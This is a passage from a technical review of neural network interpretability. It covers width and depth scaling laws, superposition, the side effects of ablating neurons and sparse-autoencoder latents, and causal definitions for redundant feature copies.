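Different mechanisms can produce the same exponent. The dot product of two random m-dimensional unit vectors is a sum of m small, independent terms, and its average square is 1/m. The squared error of an average over m independent estimates also falls as 1/m, and the clones in image classifiers show that real networks do this kind of averaging. Either process would produce a width exponent near 1.

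Widening a standard transformer doesn't separate the effect of less interference between features from the effect of more duplication. Doubling the width normally doubles both the dimensions in the residual stream and the neurons in each feed-forward layer, so features can overlap less and more neurons can perform the same function. It would be more informative to train models with the same stream width but different numbers of neurons per layer. If the loss depends mainly on interference in the stream, adding neurons should help much less than adding dimensions.

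### What overlapping token directions can show

The Welch bound guarantees some overlap in the unembedding matrix however the language model works, because 50,000 token directions cannot all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions. So the overlap is not evidence against the resource model, even though that model includes no overlap.

The size of the overlaps adds little evidence about the effect of training. With 50,000 tokens in 4,000 dimensions, the smallest possible mean squared overlap is 0.00023, and random directions average 0.00025. Training could therefore lower the mean by at most 8 percent from its random value. A mean near 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, shows that the tokens are not crowded into a small part of the space, but an untrained matrix would also have a mean near this value.

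Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, make this point more generally for feature directions. They divided the interference that remains under the best linear readout by the theoretical minimum. The ratio was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 for random directions. For forty published matrices of directions from trained models, at least 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, it was between 1.0055 and 1.2018. Autoencoders trained on a model with random weights came closer to the minimum, at 1.0038 to 1.0065, than those trained in the same way on the real model. In these cases, what the model had learned moved the directions away from the minimum.

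In Liu and colleagues' toy model, the overlaps between well-represented features were mostly more even than those between random vectors, especially when the features had similar frequencies. This is evidence that the model learned the arrangement, but their argument about language models relies on the mean overlap, which cannot show whether an arrangement was learned.

A more basic problem is that tokens may not be the features. For example, the 65,536 tokens in a vocabulary could each have a different combination of 16 yes-or-no properties, such as whether the token is a verb or starts with a capital letter. Suppose each property has its own dimension, and a token's direction has +1/4 in that dimension for yes and −1/4 for no. The properties are then at right angles, so they do not interfere with one another. But the token directions have a mean squared overlap of almost exactly 1/16, the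 Welch minimum for that many vectors in 16 dimensions. Someone who treated the tokens as features would diagnose strong superposition in a model that has none.

Real models surely track more than 16 properties, but the example shows that we cannot tell from the unembedding matrix how many features share the stream. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that these measurements do not identify the mechanism behind the scaling of loss in the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

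Evidence from inside the network is mixed. The autoencoder counts for Pythia-70M support scarcity if the latents correspond to real features. But the GPT-2-sized model in Oskin's study left most of the width of its residual stream unused, which would be surprising if it were short of dimensions. Scarce width is still a plausible explanation for the scaling data, mainly because language has so many rare features to represent, but the exponent and the token overlaps do little to confirm it.

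### Separating width from depth

A later study with some of the same authors gave width and depth separate terms. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted

L = c₁/m^α₁ + c₂/ℓ^α₂ + c₃/D^α₃ + L₀

to data from the Chinchilla study, where ℓ is the number of layers. They left out the 40 models with the highest loss, most of which were at an early stage of training, and kept 203. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The formula's average error was 0.4 percent, and it was equally accurate on models held out from the fit.

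The depth exponent is the least certain of the three. When Liu and colleagues repeated the fit on 200 random resamples of the data, the exponent averaged 1.01 and varied by only 0.02, far less than the standard error of 0.3 from the main fit. The gap between these two estimates of uncertainty is a reason to trust the larger one. With that estimate, the exponent could be from about 0.6 to 1.8, but a value of 3 is very unlikely, which matters for the choice between mechanisms below.

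Other model families provide weaker tests. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) fixes the exponents for width and depth at 1 and lets only the coefficients vary. Its results are consistent with the Pythia models, but these cover too small a range of sizes to be conclusive. In the Farseer family, width is exactly proportional to depth, so no fit can separate their effects.

*The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports an apparent counterexample. A 24-layer model of width 512 had a loss of 3.468, 0.033 higher than a 16-layer model of the same width. A 32-layer model, at 3.441, was also slightly worse than the 16-layer one. Under a simple inverse law, loss should have fallen with each increase in depth. These models are small, and Liu and colleagues expect their formula to hold only when width and depth are both large, but the result is a reason not to apply it to every model.

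If the formula is right, width matters more than depth in a well-proportioned model. Making a model one percent wider adds about two percent more parameters, while making it one percent deeper adds only one percent. At the best shape for a given number of parameters, the width term is therefore twice the depth term. Liu and Gore estimate that the best width for the Chinchilla models was about 64 times the number of layers. The optimum is flat, since any ratio between about 20 and 180 raises the reducible part of the loss, the part above L₀, by less than 5 percent.

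### Three ways to use many layers

An inverse law for depth could have several causes. Liu and colleagues compare three ways in which a network might use its layers.

| Use of depth | What an additional layer provides | Expected depth exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | A further level of abstraction | Depends on the data |
| Procedural assembly | A finer step along a smooth path | 3 after full training |
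| Ensemble averaging | Another estimate of the same change | 1 |

The last two exponents come from adding up errors. In procedural assembly, the layers approximate a smooth curve with ℓ short steps, each with an error of order 1/ℓ². If the errors are independent, their total grows as the square root of their number, so it is of order √ℓ/ℓ², or 1/ℓ^(3/2). The loss grows as the square of this total, so it falls as 1/ℓ³. In ensemble averaging, each layer approximates the whole transformation and contributes 1/ℓ of the result, with an error of order 1/ℓ. The total error is of order √ℓ/ℓ, or 1/√ℓ, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ.

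To find out which applies, they followed the residual stream through the 24 layers of Pythia-410m for two million tokens of web text. The first and last layers turned the vector by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6 percent of tokens, the layers in between turned it by roughly 26 degrees each. For the other 0.4 percent, the vector stopped changing early. Those they checked were the first tokens of documents.

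The middle layers of deeper Pythia models made smaller turns, roughly in inverse proportion to depth, so the extra layers divided the work into smaller steps. Under compositional assembly, easy tokens should instead need fewer layers than hard ones, and a deeper model should repeat the early layers of a shallower one before adding new levels.

Procedural assembly would also produce small, even turns. But successive updates along a smooth path should point in similar directions, and in Pythia-410m they were only weakly correlated.

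The researchers then trained small residual networks to show what each regime looks like. The teacher networks had 128 layers and the students had between 6 and 48. When every teacher layer had the same weights, the teacher followed a smooth path, and the students' depth exponent reached 3 by the end of training. When the teacher's layers had independent random weights, the exponent stayed near 1. These students' updates were also small, even and nearly at right angles to each other, much like those in the language models. Liu and colleagues conclude that ensemble averaging is the likely cause of the inverse law.

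However, a smooth teacher also produced an exponent near 1 when its output distribution was sharply peaked, because the students then learned slowly and had not finished training. The next token in real text is often nearly certain, so the same could be true of language models. Liu and colleagues set this case aside because they are interested in depth's effect after training has converged. The weak correlation between updates is therefore an important part of their argument.

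### How similar the layers are

Small turns in the residual stream are weaker evidence of similar layers than they look, because the stream is a running sum. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it, so no two layers do the same thing. After 12 layers the stream has length √12, and the thirteenth layer turns it by only 16 degrees, so the states before and after that layer are very similar.

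Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, turn this into a baseline. Their measure, effective depth, summarises how similar the states at different layers are. It equals the number of layers if the states have nothing in common and 1 if they are all the same. For L layers whose updates are completely unrelated, it is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2, so a low value is not evidence that a model wastes its layers.

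The researchers measured sixteen language models, and fifteen were below even this baseline, by 21 to 44 percent. The sixteenth was also below it once they corrected for unusually large activations. Most of the gap came from correlations between the layers' updates, which seems to contradict the weak correlations in Pythia-410m.

Both results could be correct, because the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues compared the directions of neighbouring updates for individual tokens, while Gahtan and colleagues averaged over whole passages and used a similarity measure that ignores rotations. Two layers that respond to the same properties of a text but write in different directions would look unrelated in the first study and similar in the second. Such layers would be at least partly redundant.

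But near-right angles between the layers' updates limit how much the layers can have in common for any one token. If two updates of equal length are 80 degrees apart and consist of a shared part plus unrelated parts, the shared part makes up 17 percent of each update's squared length. In the averaging account, the rest is error that later cancels out, but it could also be useful work that differs from layer to layer. The angles alone cannot show which it is, and Liu and colleagues say their analysis does not reveal what individual layers do.

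### Layers with distinct jobs

The averaging account also has exceptions. The first and last layers appear to have functions that don't depend on the model's depth. Leaving them out, by using ℓ − 2 in place of ℓ, changed the fitted depth exponent from 1.2 ± 0.3 to 1.1 ± 0.2, slightly closer to the prediction. In the OPT models, the last few layers, not just the final one, seem to form a separate group.

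The middle layers may not all have the same function either. Liu and colleagues repeated an experiment on factual recall with Pythia-12b, which should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the input vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model failed, and then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring it helped in a group of earlier layers at the building's name and in a group of later layers at "downtown". The earlier layers seem to retrieve what the model has stored about the building, and the later layers seem to extract the city.

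This suggests that different groups of layers have different functions and that averaging takes place within each group. A model needs only a limited number of groups, so adding layers would mostly enlarge the existing groups, and the inverse law would still hold.

### Removing layers

If many layers do similar work, a model should still work without some of them. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) summarises several studies that found this. Men and others removed many middle layers with limited damage, and Gromov and others found that some models tolerated losing up to half of their deeper layers. Another method merged later layers into earlier ones with little loss of quality.

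Researchers disagree about which layers are most expendable. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) found that deeper blocks changed the hidden state least, except for blocks that included the final layer, and that larger models had wider stretches of such layers. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) found that, apart from the first layer, removing a single layer harmed text prediction more the deeper the layer was, so shallower layers were more redundant. The two studies used different tests, and a layer that changes the hidden state only slightly may still make an important change. Architecture also matters, since similar layers are adjacent in some models and spread over the whole depth in others, according to *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026).

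A layer may be removable because it contributes very little, like the prunable units of Casper and colleagues, whether or not other layers do the same work. Some of the research that *Write Back the Δ* reviews attributes the redundancy to normalisation, which causes deeper layers to contribute progressively less.

Averaging alone also doesn't explain why a model can lose half of its deeper layers. If 24 layers each supply 1/24 of a required change, removing 12 of them leaves only half of the change. The remaining layers can average out their random errors, but they cannot make up the missing half unless they respond to the deletion or a later normalisation rescales the result. Layer deletion shows that many layers are not individually essential, but it is weaker evidence that they estimate the same quantity.

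### Short of width, redundant in depth

A model can have too little width and still have redundant layers, because all its layers share one residual stream. Each additional layer adds neurons and attention heads, but it reads from and writes to the same m dimensions. It can correct errors in what earlier layers computed without giving the features more dimensions.

Suppose the width term contributes 0.2 to the loss and the depth term 0.1, matching the 2 to 1 ratio of a well-proportioned model. Doubling the number of layers lowers the total from 0.3 to 0.25. Adding more layers brings it closer to 0.2 but never below, because the width term stays at 0.2. Doubling the width instead halves the width term and leaves the depth term at 0.1.

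The depth measurements conflict with an assumption Song and colleagues made in applying the resource model, that current language models are already deep enough for further layers not to help. They inferred that widening a model at constant depth would be the better way to scale, with loss falling as 1/N^(1/2). If the depth term is real, widening would stop reducing the loss much once the loss from limited depth dominates.

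The two resources are probably not completely separate. Copies that write in the same direction take up no extra room in the stream, but layers whose updates are nearly at right angles spread their errors over many dimensions, and those errors could interfere with other features. The formula with separate terms for width and depth leaves out such interactions, which Liu and colleagues expect to matter mainly in small models.

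If the averaging account is right, redundant layers are also not spare in the strict sense, because each one still lowers the loss a little, even though no single layer is essential. Liu and colleagues describe this way of using depth as inefficient but robust, and suggest that residual connections may encourage it.

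## Ablation when features share directions

If a language model's residual stream is as crowded as the scaling data suggest, removing one feature will also damage the features that overlap with it. We can calculate that damage exactly in a toy model.

### Removing one feature from the pentagon

Take the pentagon's five directions w₁ to w₅, each of length 1 and 72 degrees from the next. One way to remove feature 1 is to project out its direction, which means subtracting from the vector h whatever part of it lies along w₁:

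h′ = h − (w₁·h)w₁.

The reading w₁·h′ is then zero on every input, so feature 1 is gone. Now suppose that only feature j is present, at strength 1, so that h = wⱼ. Before the projection, its own reading was 1. Afterwards it is

wⱼ·h′ = 1 − (w₁·wⱼ)².

The two neighbours of feature 1 each have a dot product of 0.31 with it and keep 90 percent of their own reading. The two far features each have a dot product of −0.81 with it and keep only 35 percent. The losses, about 0.10 for each neighbour and 0.65 for each far feature, add up to 1.5. These figures apply before the bias and the ReLU.

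The far features lose the most even though their overlap with feature 1 is negative. While the network runs normally, negative overlap does little harm because of the ReLU, and Elimadi describes only positive overlap as harmful interference. The loss from projection depends on the square of the overlap, so the sign makes no difference. In the extreme case, two features point in opposite directions, and projecting out one deletes the other completely.

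A damaged feature can also look like a different one. When feature 3 is present alone, the projection reduces the reading of feature 3 to 0.35 and raises the reading of feature 2 from 0.31 to 0.56, so the later layers would detect feature 2.

### The total damage

For any set of directions of length 1, projecting out feature i costs the other features a total of Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)². The same sum appears in the capacity formula of Scherlis and colleagues, which for such directions is

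Cᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²).

Rearranging gives the total collateral loss:

Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² = 1/Cᵢ − 1.

Removing a feature with a dimension of its own therefore does not harm other features. Each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 0.4, which gives the collateral loss of 1.5 calculated above. If n features are spread evenly over d dimensions, each has a capacity of d/n and the collateral loss is n/d − 1. An uneven arrangement can protect some features, but it cannot lower the average loss, because the capacities cannot add up to more than d.

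The loss can fall on one feature or be spread over many, and the total does not distinguish these cases. In an opposite pair, the total is 1 and all of it falls on a single feature. With 10,000 features spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, the total is 9, but the other features each lose less than 0.1 percent on average. Later layers might well tolerate such small losses. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports signs that language models suppress interference, which requires them to respond differently to feature directions than to other directions.

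But real features are unlikely to spread evenly. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes "structural interference", in which related features share a subspace and unrelated groups are at right angles to each other. Removing a feature then mainly damages the features related to it. If the loss of 9 were split evenly among 20 related features, each would lose 45 percent of its reading.

### How sparsity, bias and ReLU change the damage

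Projection does less damage when features are rare, because an absent feature has no signal to lose. But sparsity reduces the target's loss in the same proportion as the other features' losses. If each pentagon feature is independently present on 1 percent of inputs, feature 1 loses 0.01 on average over all inputs and the other four together lose 0.015, so the ratio is still 1.5.

The bias and the ReLU erase small changes in the readings of absent features. This prevents most false detections in a wide layer, where most features are absent and most overlaps are small. They protect much less in the pentagon. With a bias of −0.31, the output for a far feature falls from 0.69 to 0.04, because the weakened reading is barely above the threshold. This is a loss of about 95 percent, compared with 65 percent without the bias.

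Projection is a form of zero ablation, since it sets the component of h along w₁ to zero. If the five features are equally frequent and equally strong, their directions cancel and the average component is also zero, so mean ablation gives the same result. Otherwise, mean ablation adds the same constant to every input, which restores the typical level of the other readings. Before the ReLU, however, the difference between inputs with and without a feature shrinks by the same fraction under both methods.

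The average can be misleading for a neuron that carries many features. Suppose 20 features each raise a neuron's activation by 1 on 1 percent of inputs. Together they raise the mean by 0.2, so mean ablation leaves a small contribution from all 20 features on every input. The mean also depends on which inputs are averaged. If they are all in French, the mean includes the neuron's response to French, and the ablation leaves that response in place.

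### Two attribution errors

Removing a neuron is also a projection, this time along a coordinate axis. If the pentagon's first neuron lies along w₁, setting it to zero has the effects calculated above. Setting the second neuron to zero leaves feature 1 unchanged but reduces each of its neighbours by 90 percent and each of the far features by 35 percent. Calling this neuron "the neuron for feature 2" would therefore describe only part of its effect.

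The first error is to attribute the whole effect of an ablation to one feature. The effect combines the contributions of every feature the neuron carries, which depend on how often each feature is present and how the output uses it. They can also cancel. If one feature raises the correct token's logit by 2 through the neuron and another lowers it by 2, removing the neuron leaves that logit unchanged on prompts that contain both. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that disabling part of a distributed system affects more than the functions associated with that part.

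The second error comes from testing on a narrow set of prompts. Suppose an experimenter projects out w₁ and tests only prompts that contain feature 1. On each prompt the target loses 1, while the other four features together lose 0.015 on average because they are rarely present. The ablation appears to affect its target 67 times as strongly as the other features combined. Over all inputs, however, it removes more from the other features than from the target.

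### Removing neurons from language models

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, give an example of ablation damage that a benchmark testing only stereotypes would miss. They identified the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to stereotyped predictions, such as assuming that a nurse is female, and set the top 50 to zero. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68 to 47 percent. On prompts where the gender follows from the meaning of a word, such as "sister", the probability of the correct answer also fell, from 91 to 80 percent. The model preferred the correct answer on all of these prompts before the ablation and on about 90 percent of them afterward. Superposition may not be the cause, because the model might use a single gender feature for both kinds of prediction.

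Neuron ablation can be much more selective when the tasks are distant. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 46 tasks and six models. For each task, the researchers replaced the activations of the most important 0.1 percent of neurons with their values on an alternative input, then tested the model on every other task. Ablating the neurons for one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4 percent, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 percent. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results. These neurons evidently carry little that the other domains need, but each could still carry many features, provided they all concern language.

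Ablation can sometimes impair a model's handling of one sense of a word without impairing another. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares neurons that respond to one sense of an ambiguous word with neurons that respond equally to both. Across 53 words in GPT-2, mean ablation of the selective neurons raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Removing the same number of unselective neurons changed perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17, respectively. In a separate test on the word "match", removing unselective neurons harmed both senses about equally.

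### Subtracting a learned feature instead

One natural response is to remove features rather than neurons. Researchers usually look for features with sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production language model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

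In theory, ablating an autoencoder latent can solve the problem completely. Projection removes (w₁·h)w₁, which includes contributions from other features. Ablating the latent removes only f̂₁w₁, where f̂₁ is the autoencoder's estimate of feature 1's strength. If the estimate is exact, the remaining vector is f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + f₄w₄ + f₅w₅, which is what the layer would have contained without feature 1. The other readings still change, but only because they lose the interference from feature 1.

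The result therefore depends on the estimate. Suppose the encoder calculates f̂₁ = ReLU(w₁·h − 0.31). When any one of the other four features is present alone, w₁·h is 0.31 or −0.81, so the estimate is zero, the ablation changes nothing, and the collateral loss falls from 1.5 to zero. However, the encoder also removes feature 1 incompletely. When feature 1 is present alone, the estimate is 0.69, so almost a third of the feature remains. When features 1 and 3 are both present, w₁·h is only 0.19 and the ablation removes nothing.

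Autoencoders also fail to capture part of the activations. Those of Templeton and colleagues left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained. Experimenters often add this remainder back after an ablation, so any part of the feature that the autoencoder missed survives. Templeton and colleagues say they lack a rigorous way to check whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

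Removing latents can nevertheless have large, targeted effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports an experiment on a task that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Removing nine latents selected for that task cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing random sets of nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6 percent on average. This shows that the model needs those nine latents for the task, but not whether it also uses them for anything else.

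Experiments that test whether ablation affects other tasks have mixed results. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), removing groups of latents for facts about countries left accuracy on most other tasks at or near 100 percent. Removing groups for transforming verbs lowered accuracy on every task, in some cases to between 62 and 73 percent.

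Removing a latent can also have no visible effect. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) describes a latent that responds to biology texts. Setting it to zero did not noticeably change the model, so the researchers forced it to negative values whenever it was active. This is stronger than ablation because it adds a vector in the opposite direction. Performance on unrelated questions did not drop at values down to −30, but some randomly chosen latents caused large side effects.

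Side effects also depend on how many latents the experimenter changes. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed above 99 percent with 10 to 20 latents, but changing 30 began to reduce the model's usefulness at stronger settings. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for autoencoders, scores the removal of biology knowledge only at settings that keep accuracy above 99 percent on unrelated subjects, such as geography and US history. This excludes settings that cause obvious damage, but the test would not detect damage to skills outside those subjects.

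### Recovered features that ablation does not affect

Bal's audit tested autoencoders on the eight-dimensional toy model that had stored 22 of its 32 features, so that latents could be compared with known features. Each autoencoder had 128 latents and kept only the k most active on each input. Bal counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and a latent's was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each feature alone, set its matching latent to zero, and compared the drop in that feature's output with the average change in the others.

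With k = 4, the autoencoder recovered all 22 features, and in the first run the median drop was 169 times the average change elsewhere. But for two of the features, the matching latent never fired, so removing it did nothing, even though the cosine similarity was above 0.999. With k = 13, the matching latents of 17 features never fired. The abstract describes this as up to 77 percent of the features that pass the recovery test, but only one of the 17 had passed it. In a more tightly controlled second run, the matching latent never fired for 2 of 22 recovered features with k = 4 and 3 of 18 with k = 13.

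Opposite pairs account for all five cases in the second run. Features 1 and 8, for example, pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, and the same latent was the best match for both. The encoder passes only positive values, so the latent fired for feature 1 but never for feature 8. When Bal forced it to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the average change elsewhere, so the latent had the correct direction for feature 8 even though it did not detect that feature.

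This result depends partly on how Bal matched latents to features. If he had required a positive cosine, this latent would not have matched feature 8. Projecting out the same direction would instead delete both features. Bal also presented one feature at a time, so the high ratios do not account for damage to other features that would normally be present with it.

Bal also tested a published autoencoder for GPT-2 on 83 concepts, each defined by a few prompts. With the cosine threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matching latents never fired. Across the seven, the median effect of ablation on a concept's own words was only 1.6 times the effect on other concepts' words. The sample is too small to estimate a general rate, but these ablations were far less selective than those in the toy model.

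The choice of autoencoder can change the result of an ablation even when the language model is the same. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents tied to a single word. In 178 of 208 layer tests, removing these latents lowered the word's logit more than removing comparable latents did. In Gemma-3-1B, the word's rank in the layer's predictions stayed within twice its original value after removal for 91 percent of the latents from one type of autoencoder and 68 percent from another. A third type reached 96 to 98 percent, but it was tested only on other language models, which could explain the difference.

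### Latents compared with neurons

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the two kinds of ablation. For six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, they estimated each unit's importance on each of 1,000 examples and kept the units that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of them. They set these units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Their specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own units minus the average drop from removing the other tasks' units. A gap of zero means that removing a task's own units lowers its accuracy by the same amount, on average, as removing another task's units.

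| Models | Units removed | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five models | Attention heads and whole feed-forward layers | 0.7 points |
| Average of five models | Neurons | 29.4 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | Neurons | 29.7% of original accuracy |
| Gemma-2-2B | Autoencoder latents | 28.3% of original accuracy |

Ablating neurons was much more specific than ablating whole layers and heads, but ablating latents brought no further gain. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions about neurons and larger components using mean ablation. Superposition could explain why ablating the larger components was so unspecific, since a layer carries features for many tasks, but so could general-purpose processing that every task needs.

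*MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, includes a test that penalises side effects. It measures whether an intervention can change one stored fact about a city, such as its continent, without changing its country or language. The researchers replaced a value with the one from another prompt instead of deleting it. The table shows the percentage of correct outcomes in Gemma-2, averaged over layers.

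| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected coordinates of the hidden vector | 66 | 53 | 54 |
| Selected autoencoder latents | 64 | 49 | 53 |
| Directions trained to isolate the fact | 75 | 57 | 62 |

Removing latents has worked better than removing neurons in at least one setting, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies but partly relies on gender. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) notes that the researchers could not interpret the relevant neurons, so they selected neurons by their measured effect on gender predictions, which gave the neuron method an unfair advantage. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) selected both neurons and latents in a similar way, with up to 200 units for each method, and removing latents still worked better.

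The reply is therefore right in principle, but current autoencoders often do not provide the benefit. In the city test, directions trained for a particular fact outperformed individual coordinates, so looking beyond neurons can help. But an experimenter has to specify the fact in advance to train those directions, whereas an autoencoder has to find its features without being told what to look for.

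## Ablation when a feature has several copies

An ablation that removes one carrier of a feature and damages no other feature can still mislead an experimenter if the feature has other carriers. The feature may look unimportant because the ablation removed too little of it.

### Three copies and a rival

Suppose a language model is choosing between two next tokens. Three neurons carry the same feature, and each adds 2 to the logit, or score, of the correct token. Nothing else contributes to that token's score, so it is 6. The other token has a score of 3, so the model picks the correct one.

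Removing one copy lowers the answer's score to 4, which is still higher than the rival's. Removing two lowers it to 2, and the rival wins. An experimenter who removes the copies one at a time and checks only which token wins will conclude that none of them has any effect. Recording the score shows that each removal lowers it by 2, a third of what the three copies supply together.

Even if the copies stay the same, how much the answer depends on any one of them changes with the rival's score. If the rival had 1, any one copy would be enough. If it had 5, the model would need all three, and removing any of them would change the answer.

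More generally, suppose k copies each add c to the answer's score and the rival has a score of r. The answer wins with n copies working if nc is greater than r. Let m, the number of copies needed, be the smallest such n. Removing one copy changes the answer only if m = k, and the smallest group whose removal changes it contains k − m + 1 copies. In the example, k is 3 and m is 2, so that group has two copies.

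Testing many prompts helps if the rival's score varies enough. If the score is spread evenly between 0 and 6, removing one copy changes the answer on one third of prompts, those where the rival scores above 4. The drop in average accuracy then equals the copy's true share. But if the rival never scores above 4, testing more prompts doesn't help, because accuracy stays the same on all of them.

### When single effects add up to the whole

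Let g(n) be the measured output when n of the k copies are working. Removing all the copies changes the output by g(k) − g(0), while the k single ablations have effects that add up to

k · [g(k) − g(k − 1)].

There are three simple cases:

- If the copies' contributions add, each single ablation has 1/k of the whole effect, and the sum equals the whole.
- If any one copy suffices, each single ablation has no effect, and the sum is zero.
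- If the model needs every copy, each single ablation has the whole effect, and the sum is k times too large.

The sum is correct whenever the last copy contributes the average amount. This is always true if g is a straight line, but it can also happen by coincidence, so a correct sum does not prove that the contributions add. For example, if the outputs for zero to three copies are 0, 3, 4 and 6, the last copy adds 2, which is the average, although the first adds 3 and the second adds 1.

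Many common measures, such as probability, are nonlinear in the scores. If the two tokens are the only candidates, scores of 6 and 3 give the answer a probability of 0.95. Removing the three copies one at a time lowers this to 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. The first removal lowers the probability by 0.22, and three times that is 0.66, well short of the total drop of 0.91. With ten copies, the answer would have a score of 20, and removing one copy would lower its probability by less than one in a million, even though that copy supplies a tenth of the score.

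Recording the score does not always solve the problem, because a later neuron can saturate too. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two neurons that feed a third, whose activation levels off once either is active. When both are active, removing one has little effect on the third neuron and therefore on the score.

An analysis can miss even additive copies. Researchers often keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold. As Mueller points out, this turns a continuous measurement back into a yes-or-no result. If a feature has more than 20 equal copies, each contributes less than 5 percent of the score, so a 5 percent threshold would exclude them all. If networks copy some kinds of feature more than others, the analysis will be biased against the more heavily copied kinds.

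### Overdetermination

Most ablations are a version of what lawyers call the but-for test, which checks whether the outcome would have been different without a given component. In the example, every copy fails this test, even though the copies together are the only reason the answer wins.

This is a case of overdetermination. According to a common definition in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), an outcome is overdetermined if two or more distinct sets of causes are each sufficient for it. Here, any two of the three copies are sufficient for the answer, so it does not depend on any particular copy.

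Under the definition of actual causation in Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, however, each copy is a cause. The definition allows an analyst to change some of the other variables before applying the but-for test. If we first switch off copy 2, the answer still wins by 4 to 3, as the definition requires. If we then also remove copy 1, the answer drops to 2 and loses, so copy 1 is a cause. The same argument works for the other two copies.

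The freedom to change other variables can also produce false causes. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes an election in which candidate A gets 17 votes, B gets 2 and C gets none. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C instead, A would have had 9 votes and C 8. If one of B's supporters had then switched to C, A and C would have tied. The original definition therefore counts that person's vote for B as a cause of A's victory. An experimenter who sets other components to arbitrary values could make an irrelevant component look important in the same way.

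Halpern's modified definition lets the analyst hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Copy 1 is then not a cause by itself, because the answer stays the same when copy 1 is removed and the other copies keep working. Any two of the three copies together are a cause, so each copy is "part of" a cause. If the rival had 5, each copy would be a cause by itself. The modified definition therefore distinguishes copies that can replace one another from copies that are all necessary, while the original definition calls every copy a cause in both situations. Halpern sees some merit in each treatment.

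*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes another family of definitions, in which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Copy 1 is a cause under these definitions because copies 1 and 2 together are enough to beat the rival, but copy 2 alone is not.

Under any of these definitions, removing components one at a time from an otherwise intact network is not enough, and this matters more to experimenters than which definition they choose. Mueller recommends also activating a component on inputs where it is normally inactive. This works if the rival has a score of 1, because one copy alone makes the answer win. If the rival scores 3, one copy supplies only 2, so neither removing nor activating a single copy changes which answer wins.

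The three copies are all active before any ablation, so they are a case of overdetermination rather than preemption. In preemption, one cause produces the outcome first, and a second would have produced it otherwise. Mueller counts components that become active only after an ablation as cases of preemption.

### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides an outcome among its contributors. A component's value is the average of what it adds over every possible order of adding the components. With the rival at 3, the answer starts to win when the second copy is added. Three copies can be added in six orders, and each copy is second in two of them, so each has a value of 1/3. Measured on the score, each copy always adds 2, which is also a third of the total. Shapley values always add up to the whole effect, unlike the effects of single ablations.

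Interchangeable copies get equal shares regardless of how many the model needs, so a value of 1/3 does not show whether any two copies are enough or whether removing one would change anything.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* proposes a measure that does depend on this. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + n), where n is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of an election. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters have to switch before one vote is decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1.

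The table applies both measures to the three copies. Effects are on the answer, so 1 means that the answer changes.

| Rival's score | Copies needed | Effect of removing one copy | Shapley value of each copy | Responsibility of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

Responsibility distinguishes the three situations, but it does not divide the credit. With the rival at 3, the copies' responsibilities add up to 1.5.

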